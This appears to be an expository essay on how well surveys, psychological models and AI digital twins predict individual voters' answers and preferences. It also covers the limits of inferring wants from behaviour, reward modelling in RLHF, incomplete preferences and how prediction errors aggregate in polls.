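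Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), arguing that most people have stable views but that vague questions measure them badly. The panel data fitted both his account and Converse's, because three rounds of yes/no answers can't separate them. Averaging many questions on the same issue can help separate them, because it can reveal an attitude that individual questions obscure but can't create one that people don't have. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder tried this in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) and found that people's positions on broad issues became steadily more stable as they added questions. So our voter may have a lasting view about public spending even if her answer about transport is close to a guess.

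In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller offered an explanation of how people's answers could be somewhat stable without being fixed. He proposed that people have many considerations, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, and that these often conflict. When asked a question, a person averages over the few that come to mind, and a different few may come to mind next time.

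As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of our voter's considerations favour more spending on transport, and that she samples some at random and follows the majority. If she thinks of only one, she will answer "too little" 60% of the time, rising to 65% with three and 68% with five. She would therefore answer more consistently if she thought for longer, even if her views stayed the same.

Zaller's account also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In an American survey experiment from 1948, about 37% of people said the United States should admit reporters from communist countries when that question came first. About 73% said so when interviewers first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters, because that question had brought fairness to mind. Some of what looks like noise in a survey is therefore predictable from the questionnaire. To use this for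 a real vote, the campaign would need to know both the balance of considerations our voter holds and what will be on her mind on polling day.

### Hunger, arousal and football

Feelings can change a person's choice even when her options stay the same. Psychologists distinguish "hot" states, such as hunger, anger or sexual arousal, from calmer "cold" ones. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. When the snacks arrived and the workers could choose again, they took far more unhealthy ones than they had ordered. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein found that a small group of male students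 were more willing to consider unsafe or dishonest sexual behaviour when they were aroused.

A forecaster who ignored these states would record the differences as noise, but data on when the office workers had last eaten would make some of them predictable. The workers' own forecasts were poor because they underestimated how hunger would affect them, so a system that relies on what people say in advance about their future choices could be wrong for the same reason.

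Whether passing feelings sway elections is less clear. In *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (2010), Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo compared American election results with college football scores. A win by the local team in the ten days before an election appeared to raise the incumbent party's vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, and by more where the team had stronger support. They used betting odds to isolate surprising results, and found no such effect from games played after the election. They interpreted the results to mean that voters in a good mood reward whoever is in office.

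Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes re-examined the claim that college football wins make people favour incumbents in *College football, elections, and false-positive results in observational research* (2015) and concluded that the original result was probably a coincidence. If the claim were true, a win should help both an incumbent Democratic governor and an incumbent Republican senator in the same county on the same day, but they found no effect when they compared such races. The apparent effect was also stronger in counties with less interest in college football, and just as strong in parts of the state outside the team's home county. Professional football, which is more popular, had no detectable effect.

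Those checks count heavily against the football effect, because each tests something that ought to be true if mood were the cause. They do not show that mood never affects votes. Even if the original estimate were right, the effect would do little to make elections unpredictable, because the campaign could read the score before polling day and adjust its forecast for that county.

### Is the noise random or only unmeasured?

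Apparent noise can have a cause that researchers could have recorded, such as hunger. Perhaps all apparent noise has such a cause. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), by Luo, Xiong and colleagues, tests part of this possibility in simple gambling games, using a large dataset and flexible prediction models.

Luo and colleagues analysed 169,376 games played by 1,392 people. In each game a player faced two slot machines with different average payouts and tried to win as many points as possible. The instructions dictated the first four plays, so that the experimenters controlled what she knew about each machine. She then had either one free choice or six. Trying the machine that looks worse might earn her more points overall if she has six choices, because she can use what she learns, but she has no reason to try it if she has only one. People explore more in the longer games, and their first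 free choice is also more variable. Fitting the logistic choice formula to that first choice gave a higher estimated noise scale in the longer games.

The extra variability might be real randomness or a pattern too complicated for such a simple formula to represent. Neural networks can represent much more complicated patterns, so if the formula was missing such a pattern, the networks should have reduced the gap in accuracy between the short and long games.

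The formula correctly predicted 80.7% of first free choices in the short games and 73.2% in the long ones. Neural networks given the same kind of information did about as well, averaging 81.1% and 73.1%. Adding the player's identity raised the networks' accuracy to 81.9% and 75.9%, so some of the apparent noise was stable differences between people, but accuracy was still six points lower in the long games. Learning across games could not explain this gap, because it was already there in each player's first game. Networks that carried information forward from previous games did not remove it. Choices became easier to predict as a long game went on and there was less left to learn.

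The title claims more than this evidence can support. The networks could find patterns only in the recorded data, which did not include where players looked, whether they were fidgeting or bored, or how alert they were. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that any of these might influence a choice, and that the remaining gap does not by itself show that choices are irreducibly random. They also tested only the additional noise in long games. The networks were wrong about nearly one choice in five in the short games as well, and comparing the two conditions can't show how much of that shared error is random.

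The study does show that a more powerful model is not enough when the relevant information is missing. Luo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with eye tracking, motion tracking, and measures of heart rate and pupil size. If adding those signals closed the gap in prediction, the apparent noise would have come from missing data. To predict a vote this way, however, a campaign would have to record the signals at the moment of decision, and it cannot film our voter's eyes while she marks her ballot.

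## How well AI models predict individual people

The campaign can interview our voter before she votes and give the transcript to a language model. A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a person or type of person would. If it uses data on one particular person, it is called a digital twin. In recent tests, digital twins predicted people's answers to familiar survey questions fairly well, but they were poor at predicting how people's answers to new questions would differ.

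### Building and scoring a twin

Park and colleagues built an AI simulation of each of their 1,052 participants. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours. It followed a script that other researchers had written for a different project and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five games for real money.

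To predict a person's answers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, a prompt containing the person's interview transcript, their other survey answers and up to four new questions, and told it to answer as that person would. This does not change the model, so the twin exists only in the prompt. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of people's records and answers.

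A fair test has to keep the answer out of the prompt. Park and colleagues removed the survey questions they were predicting, and dropped 27 questions from the test because the interviewer had asked nearly the same thing. The prompt could still contain answers to closely related questions, such as someone's view of sex between teenagers when the model was predicting her view of sex before marriage. In the interviews, participants also stated the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

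To score a twin on questions with a few fixed options, researchers usually count exact matches. For questions with a scale, they often measure closeness. They divide the average gap between the predicted and true answers by the largest possible gap, then subtract the result from 1. Predicting 6 when our voter answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

A twin can do well on both measures without distinguishing between people. If 90% of voters want free bus passes for pensioners, a model that answers "yes" for everyone will be right 90% of the time. To test whether twins capture differences between people, researchers correlate the predicted and true answers to each question across everyone who answered it. A model gets no credit on this measure for predicting the same answer for everyone.

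### Familiar survey questions

Park and colleagues tested predictions on 150 General Social Survey questions, counting a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the person's answer. Guessing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, while participants who were retested repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The last column shows how much of this 20.2-point gap each method closed.

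| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing our voter's age, sex, race and politics would therefore hardly help the campaign, but a long interview would help a good deal. A predictor can match a person's original answers more often than the person does on a retest, so the twins have probably closed less of the gap to the best possible predictor than the table suggests.

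Timing may also explain part of the twins' success, because the survey answers in the prompt were collected in the same round as the answers the twins had to predict. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy with interview and survey data fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while accuracy with demographics hardly changed. The richer prompts probably reflected some passing moods or habits of answering, which would be of little use to a campaign months before an election.

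An earlier version of the study, released in 2024, became known for claiming that its simulated people were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, a figure calculated by dividing the simulations' accuracy by the participants' retest agreement. The same calculation with the current numbers gives 92% for twins with interview and survey data. But it also gives 75% for guessing the most common answer and 44% for picking answers at random, so a high figure is less impressive than it seems. Several of the researchers now have stakes in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

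Richer data did not improve the twins' predictions in the economic games. In one of them, a participant decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey data, and the difference was not statistically significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. More accurate predictions were possible, since the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21 on average. The twins chose what would earn them the most money more often than real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

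The twins were less reliable at predicting what an advertisement or other intervention would change, which a campaign needs to know when choosing between advertisements. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on both the participants and their twins, the twins with interview and survey data overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. They ranked the five effects in nearly the right order, however, so they might help a campaign choose which advertisements to test on real voters.

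### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on a harder task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and specified in advance the 164 outcomes they would measure, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

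The twins were prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that contained a person's full record. Peng and colleagues compared them with prompts that contained only 14 demographic facts or nothing about the person:

| Information about the person | Closeness | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

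The full record did not bring the twins detectably closer to people's answers than demographics did, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The full record did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.20.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how predictions can rank people better without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off in both cases, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. A campaign deciding whom to call first might find this ranking useful, even if it could not predict how any particular voter would answer.

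The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also more accurate for participants who were well educated, well paid and politically moderate, so a campaign that relied on twins would predict some voters better than others.

### How much of the missing difference is noise?

Correlations as low as 0.20 could mean that people's answers are mostly noise, in which case better twins would hardly help, or that people's answers differ in lasting ways that the twins fail to capture. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these possibilities using questions that the same people had answered twice in Twin-2K-500, about four weeks apart.

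They first subtracted the average answer to each question. If people rate the need for more transport spending at 60 out of 100 on average, and our voter rates it at 80 the first time and 70 the second, her deviations are 20 and 10 points above the average. As with other answers on a scale, the correlation between the first and second deviations across everyone estimates the share of the deviations' variance that is stable signal.

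That correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations from the average answer was stable signal and the rest was noise. If the noise is unrelated to the information available to a predictor, no predictor can explain more than 61.2% of the variance. The twins that Toubia and colleagues had built with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, explained 5.28%.

That leaves 94.7 percentage points unexplained. Noise accounts for 38.8 of them, and the other 55.9 are stable signal that the model missed. Even if all the noise were permanent, it would explain less than half of the twins' shortfall.

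The records held more useful information than the language model extracted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of recorded facts while keeping the weights small. For each question, they set the weights using some participants' answers and then predicted the answers of others. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance, nearly three times as much as the language model did. It had an advantage, though, because the language model was not given anyone's answers to the question.

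The regression still left about 46 points of stable signal unexplained. Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, 54.8 came from how each person differed on particular questions and 6.4 from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers. Our voter, for example, might care far more about buses than her other answers would suggest. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

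A better model may not be able to recover all of the missing signal, because an answer that stays the same for four weeks may still depend on facts that nobody has recorded. If some people remembered and repeated their first answers, the true stable share is also lower than 61.2%. The surest way to learn what a voter thinks about an existing issue, such as buses, is to ask her, but a campaign has no earlier answer to consult about a candidate or policy that nobody has proposed yet.

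### Why the studies seem to disagree

Toubia and colleagues reported that their AI twins were 88% as accurate as people's own retests, while Peng and colleagues found that the answers of twins of the same people barely distinguished one person from another. Much of this difference comes from how the studies scored the twins. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' scoring, the language model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. The average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined.

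That explanation does not work for Park and colleagues' current results. Their best prompted twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, which is possible only if they distinguished between people. A likelier reason is that the questions resembled ones whose answers the twins already had. The answers came from a single long survey about politics, religion, family and work, and the interviews covered many of the same topics. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about new situations mostly unrelated to the original questions.

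Both teams also tried gradient-boosted trees, a conventional machine-learning method, trained on other participants' answers. On the General Social Survey, the trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey data. In the new studies, their average correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people's answers to the question. The same kind of method did well on one set of data and badly on the other, which suggests that the questions and records matter more than the language model.

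In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found more evidence that familiar questions are easier to predict. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 of its other questions. The highest average correlation was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. The German survey asks about topics such as employment, family and household equipment, and many of those facts are easier to infer from one another than a reaction to an unfamiliar situation.

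Different models might still explain part of the disagreement. No one in these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' questions, but Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran newer open models on Twin-2K-500, and most correlations on individual questions were still below 0.30. Relevant information helped most in their personality tests, where a selection of facts closely related to personality worked almost as well as a person's full record.

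More data will therefore not necessarily help the campaign. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three open models fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of Facebook users, based on the users' posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did adding more of them. The models did worst on people with very high or very low scores. These models are older than the one Park and colleagues used, so a newer one might predict better from the same posts. Even so, collecting everything our voter has written online may be a poor substitute for asking her a few relevant questions.

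The evidence on political questions is mixed. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the digital twins that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered question-specific signal worth 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. Yet Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in politics than in other areas. One possible reason is that party and ideology predict support for well-known policies better than they predict answers to the more unusual questions Peng and colleagues asked, such as how people view someone who donates to both parties.

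### Does fine-tuning help?

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' records and those participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it with demographics instead of interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%, so fine-tuning didn't replace detailed information about the person.

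The gains may not carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 others. In the same 40, a model without this fine-tuning explained 1.77%, and a second fine-tuned version, trained by a different method, explained 1.83%.

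Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers look more human without making them more accurate. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers and used it to predict the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific signal it recovered fell from 4.31% of the variance to 1.71%. Its answers varied from person to person about as much as real ones, but it often assigned them to the wrong people. A campaign that checked only whether its simulated voters disagreed as much as real voters would have seen this as an improvement.

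### Centaur and choices in the laboratory

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human behaviour, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024) and then described in *Nature* in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts their next choice. Those earlier choices show how the person behaves in the task, so the model doesn't need biographical details. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than both the original Llama and specialised psychological models.

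Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than simulating the person. They give the example of a game in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People notice after a few rounds and switch. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right in most rounds, because each prediction is based on the person's actual last choice. But when the rule is used to simulate a player, it repeats its own last choice, so it may never switch.

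Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game by itself, with its own earlier choices in the prompt in place of a person's. When the odds swapped, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but came closer to the expected adaptation. The benchmark was a simple learning model, so this test does not directly compare Centaur with people.

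Their second test did use human data, from slot-machine games like those that Luo and colleagues analysed. People explore more in the longer games, but Centaur, playing by itself, did not. In a third task, which was not part of its training, Centaur predicted people's next choices less accurately than a specialised model did. Three tasks are few compared with the 160 experiments it learned from, but its training had covered two of the three kinds of task.

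A campaign that simulated a voter through several months of news and advertising would have the same problem. It could not correct the simulation with her real reactions, because it would be trying to predict them. Small early errors could therefore lead to larger ones later.

Other critics doubt that Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with models based on cognitive architectures, which are general theories of the mind written as computer programs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's choices shows that a model works like the mind. A campaign that wants only a forecast can ignore this objection as long as conditions resemble those in the training data.

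So far, Centaur has not helped to build better digital twins. When Peng and colleagues used it in place of GPT, their twins performed worse. They suggest that the cause might be the older Llama model it is built on, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a 2026 follow-up by Binz and colleagues. It found that giving an ordinary chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions of that person's choices in a large set of behavioural experiments. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did not improve predictions in their economic games either.

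## Inferring what people want from inconsistent choices

If the campaign's models could predict everything our voter does, the campaign could forecast her vote. But an assistant meant to help her get what she wants would still have to work out which of her actions reflect her wishes and which are mistakes.

### A smoker who says she wants to stop

Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. Most people would conclude that she means it but can't resist her cravings. Her behaviour would be the same, though, if she enjoyed smoking and said she wanted to stop only to please her family. An assistant that hid her cigarettes would help her if she really wanted to stop, but annoy her if she didn't.

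Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so

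p(R) = π

Even if the observer already knows her policy π perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching her, any reward function R fits her behaviour, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. Whatever the assistant does for her, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. These pairs all fit the smoker:

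| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To stop smoking | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | Always does what she most wants |
| To avoid exactly what she does | Always does what she least wants |
| To keep smoking | Acts as a weak-willed person with the opposite wish would |

Simplicity does not pick out the sensible account in the top row, for the following reasons:

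1. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π.
2. The three absurd accounts in the middle need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length.
3. The sensible account must also specify how strong her cravings are and which of her actions count as lapses, so it is probably longer.
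4. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little code, so the bottom row is about as simple as the top one.

The third step is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how complicated human biases are. The other steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Even if the conjecture is wrong, an assistant can't use simplicity to work out whether she wants to stop or continue. Observing her in more situations wouldn't help either. If she bought nicotine patches, that would also fit the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does.

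### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that were not learned from observation, called normative assumptions. One might be that what people say calmly about their long-term aims counts for more than what they do during a craving. With that assumption, an assistant could conclude that the smoker wants to stop. The theorem therefore rules out inferring what people want from their behaviour alone, but not from their behaviour together with some knowledge of human psychology.

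Such assumptions are risky because nobody can test them against behaviour that every rival account predicts equally well. An assistant that always believed calm statements would take cigarettes away from the woman who was only trying to please her family. Somebody also has to choose the assumptions, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

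Researchers often assume that people's mistakes are random. Under the logistic choice formula, someone who accepts a cigarette 19 times out of 20 values smoking above abstaining by about three times the noise scale. If she regrets nearly all of those cigarettes, researchers who use the formula will mistake a regular weakness for a strong preference. AI developers use the same formula to train chatbots.

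### From pairwise judgements to one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, usually has three stages:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers pool these choices and train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They fit the scores so that the logistic formula, with its noise scale fixed at 1, matches the raters' choices as closely as possible.
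3. Developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model will score A higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Two very different groups of raters could have produced this result:

- The raters are divided. Sixty of them firmly prefer A and always choose it, while forty firmly prefer B.
- The raters are undecided. Each of them has a 60% chance of choosing A on any occasion.

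Repeating the question would separate the two cases, because divided raters would all repeat their first answer, while undecided raters would do so only 52% of the time. But the reward model learns from pooled choices that don't show who made them, so it gives A the same lead in both cases. A chatbot that always gave answer A would serve the undecided raters well enough, but it would let down the two-fifths of divided raters who prefer the other answer. They would be better off if it found out which answer each rater wanted.

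Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten units each. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the judgements favour leaving the grants out.

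Pairwise choices don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such choices alone to rank options by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The reward model does rank options correctly if hidden context affects every option in the same random way. In general, however, it ranks them by their average chance of winning a comparison, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

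### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should learn a distribution of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variance in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness judgements, and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness judgements. When the researchers combined the two sets without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that information affecting the judgements was missing.

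They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new method, which rated each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, reduced this to 13.4%, but was less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model). The reduction came from using the bottom of the range, since the same version without that step scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time.

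A wide range of scores shows that judgements vary but not why, since it could come from raters who disagree with each other or from raters who are each undecided. If raters only choose between pairs, the width of the range is also uncertain. When scores follow bell curves, the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their average scores divided by their combined spread. A 60:40 split could therefore come from a gap of 1 and a spread of about 4, or from a gap of 10 and a spread of about 40.

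Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two extra labels for each answer solve this second problem. The labels record whether the answer is above a low standard ("acceptable") and a higher one ("good"). If an answer has an 84% chance of being judged at least acceptable and a 50% chance of being judged good, its average score is at the "good" standard, and its standard deviation equals the distance between the two standards.

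Fang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives on four datasets in which judgements diverged. But the extra labels came from other AI models, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how those models score answers. Even a correct estimate would not show whether raters disagreed with each other or were individually undecided. To find out, developers would need to question the same raters again, or at least record who gave each answer.

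Researchers also differ on why raters disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats much of the disagreement as error and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. That dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of those labels may be sound by a different criterion. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters can disagree because a prompt has several valid interpretations or because they hold different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some answers are uninformative because the rater had no preference.

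All of these could be true of different prompts in the same dataset. A common way to allow for differences between raters is to give each one a single reliability score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this is restrictive because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others.

### Hard choices

Sometimes a person has no preference between two options even though she knows everything relevant about them. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home with his mother. The student found neither option better, but they were not equal either. If they had been, any small improvement to one would have settled the matter, but learning that he would be slightly more useful in the war probably would not have settled it.

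Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and economists say that the person's preferences are incomplete. (A minority of philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that the person just doesn't know which.)

Suppose our voter gives candidate A 8 points for transport and 3 for hospitals, and gives candidate B 4 and 7. She thinks transport deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but no exact figure seems right to her. The last column shows A's total if a slightly better plan raises A's transport score to 8.5.

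| Weight on transport | A | B | A with a better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

A wins at one end of her range and B at the other, and the better plan doesn't change that.

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI systems designed to optimise several objectives cannot identify hard choices. Many such systems combine the objectives into a weighted sum. A system that gave transport a weight of 50% would score the candidates equally, then rank A higher as soon as the plan improved. It could never identify the candidates as incommensurable, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

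Other systems list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. The list would include both A and B, but it would also include two options that are equal. In Wang's example, it could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, although that choice is easy. Measuring the system's uncertainty doesn't help either, since it may favour neither of two options because they are equal or because it lacks information.

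Wang's argument holds against a single weighted sum and a Pareto list, but his remedy shows that it does not apply to every system built from optimisers. He suggests using several weighted sums, each with acceptable weights, and treating a choice as hard when the sums disagree. A system that used weights of both 40% and 60% would treat our voter's choice as hard, before and after the better plan. If A's hospital score rose from 3 to 5, both sums would favour A and the choice would become easy. Wang has not tested the idea, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are acceptable.

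A system could not easily learn that range from our voter's past choices if she always had to pick an option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a rational person with two aims who varies the weight between them slightly from one decision to the next. They show that she will look like someone with a single aim who makes random errors. The apparent noise is roughly

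σ = τ × |d₁ − d₂|

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the options on each aim, and τ is the amount by which her weight varies. Between A and B the differences are 4 and −4, so the noise is 8τ. If A were 4 points better on both aims, there would be no noise at all. A standard reward model would therefore record random error just where she was most torn.

That mistake could affect whether an assistant leaves a decision to her. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, an assistant can act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. If it has no uncertainty about what she wants and her choices look noisy, it never leaves the decision to her, because it predicts that she will make mistakes.

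Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't choose. In a simulation, their program learned from 100 such choices and recovered the general shape of a simulated person's two aims. This was an easy test, because the simulated person followed the assumed rule exactly and the program was built to look for two aims. Real raters might say they can't choose because they are tired, indifferent or unable to see any difference.

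Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Offering a slightly improved version of one option would not always reveal the difference, because someone may notice that one cup of tea is sweeter than another yet be unable to tell either from a third.

An assistant that allows for incomplete preferences is also undecided more often, and Benavoli and colleagues expect it to hand more decisions back to the person. That may be acceptable when the person is choosing how to vote, but Wang points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver.

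People often resolve hard choices by thinking them over until they prefer one option, even if they learn nothing new. If a voter forms her preference this way the night before an election, no earlier record can contain it. A campaign might still guess how she will vote, but an assistant that had to choose for her months earlier would have no preference to follow.

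## Predicting polls and elections

A campaign that can't predict how a voter will resolve a hard choice may still be able to forecast the total vote, because many of its errors about individuals cancel when added up. Errors in the same direction across many voters do not cancel, and pollsters, forecasters and AI models all made such errors in the US midterm elections of November 2026.

### Which errors cancel in a crowd

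Suppose the campaign predicts the votes of n people. Each prediction has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is

σ²[(1 − ρ) ÷ n + ρ]

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second stays the same however many people there are.

If each of one million voters has a 50% chance of choosing candidate A, and a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the standard deviation of each vote (σ) is 0.5. If the votes are independent, A's share will typically differ from 50% by 0.5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. If the correlation between any two votes (ρ) is 0.0016, the typical difference is about √(0.25 × 0.0016) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, which is forty times as large.

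A correlation of 0.0016 between voters means that two picked at random choose the same candidate 50.08% of the time instead of 50%. A shared shock that moves everyone's chance of choosing candidate A to either 48% or 52% would produce this correlation. Small as it is, it makes the vote share among a million voters as unpredictable as the vote share among 625 independent ones.

Within-person noise belongs mostly in the first term, so the campaign can largely ignore it when it forecasts the total.

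The formula also applies to an average of polls, with n as the number of polls and ρ as the correlation between their errors. The margin of error that pollsters publish usually covers only chance variation in whom they interviewed. For a poll of 1,000 people, it is about 3 points on a candidate's share, or 6 on the lead. If that were the only source of error, the average miss on the lead from combining ten such polls would be about 0.8 points. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the typical miss since 1998 at about 2.8 points. Most of the extra error must be common to many polls, or averaging would have removed it.

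### Vote shares and close winners

Forecasters can often predict a national vote share months ahead from "fundamentals", such as the president's approval rating and which party holds the White House. *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* (Brookings, 2025) notes that the president's party lost ground in 20 of the 22 midterms before 2026. The Economist's model combines approval ratings, results of special elections for vacant seats and national polls. For midterms since 1942, its estimates 190 days before the vote missed the vote share by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

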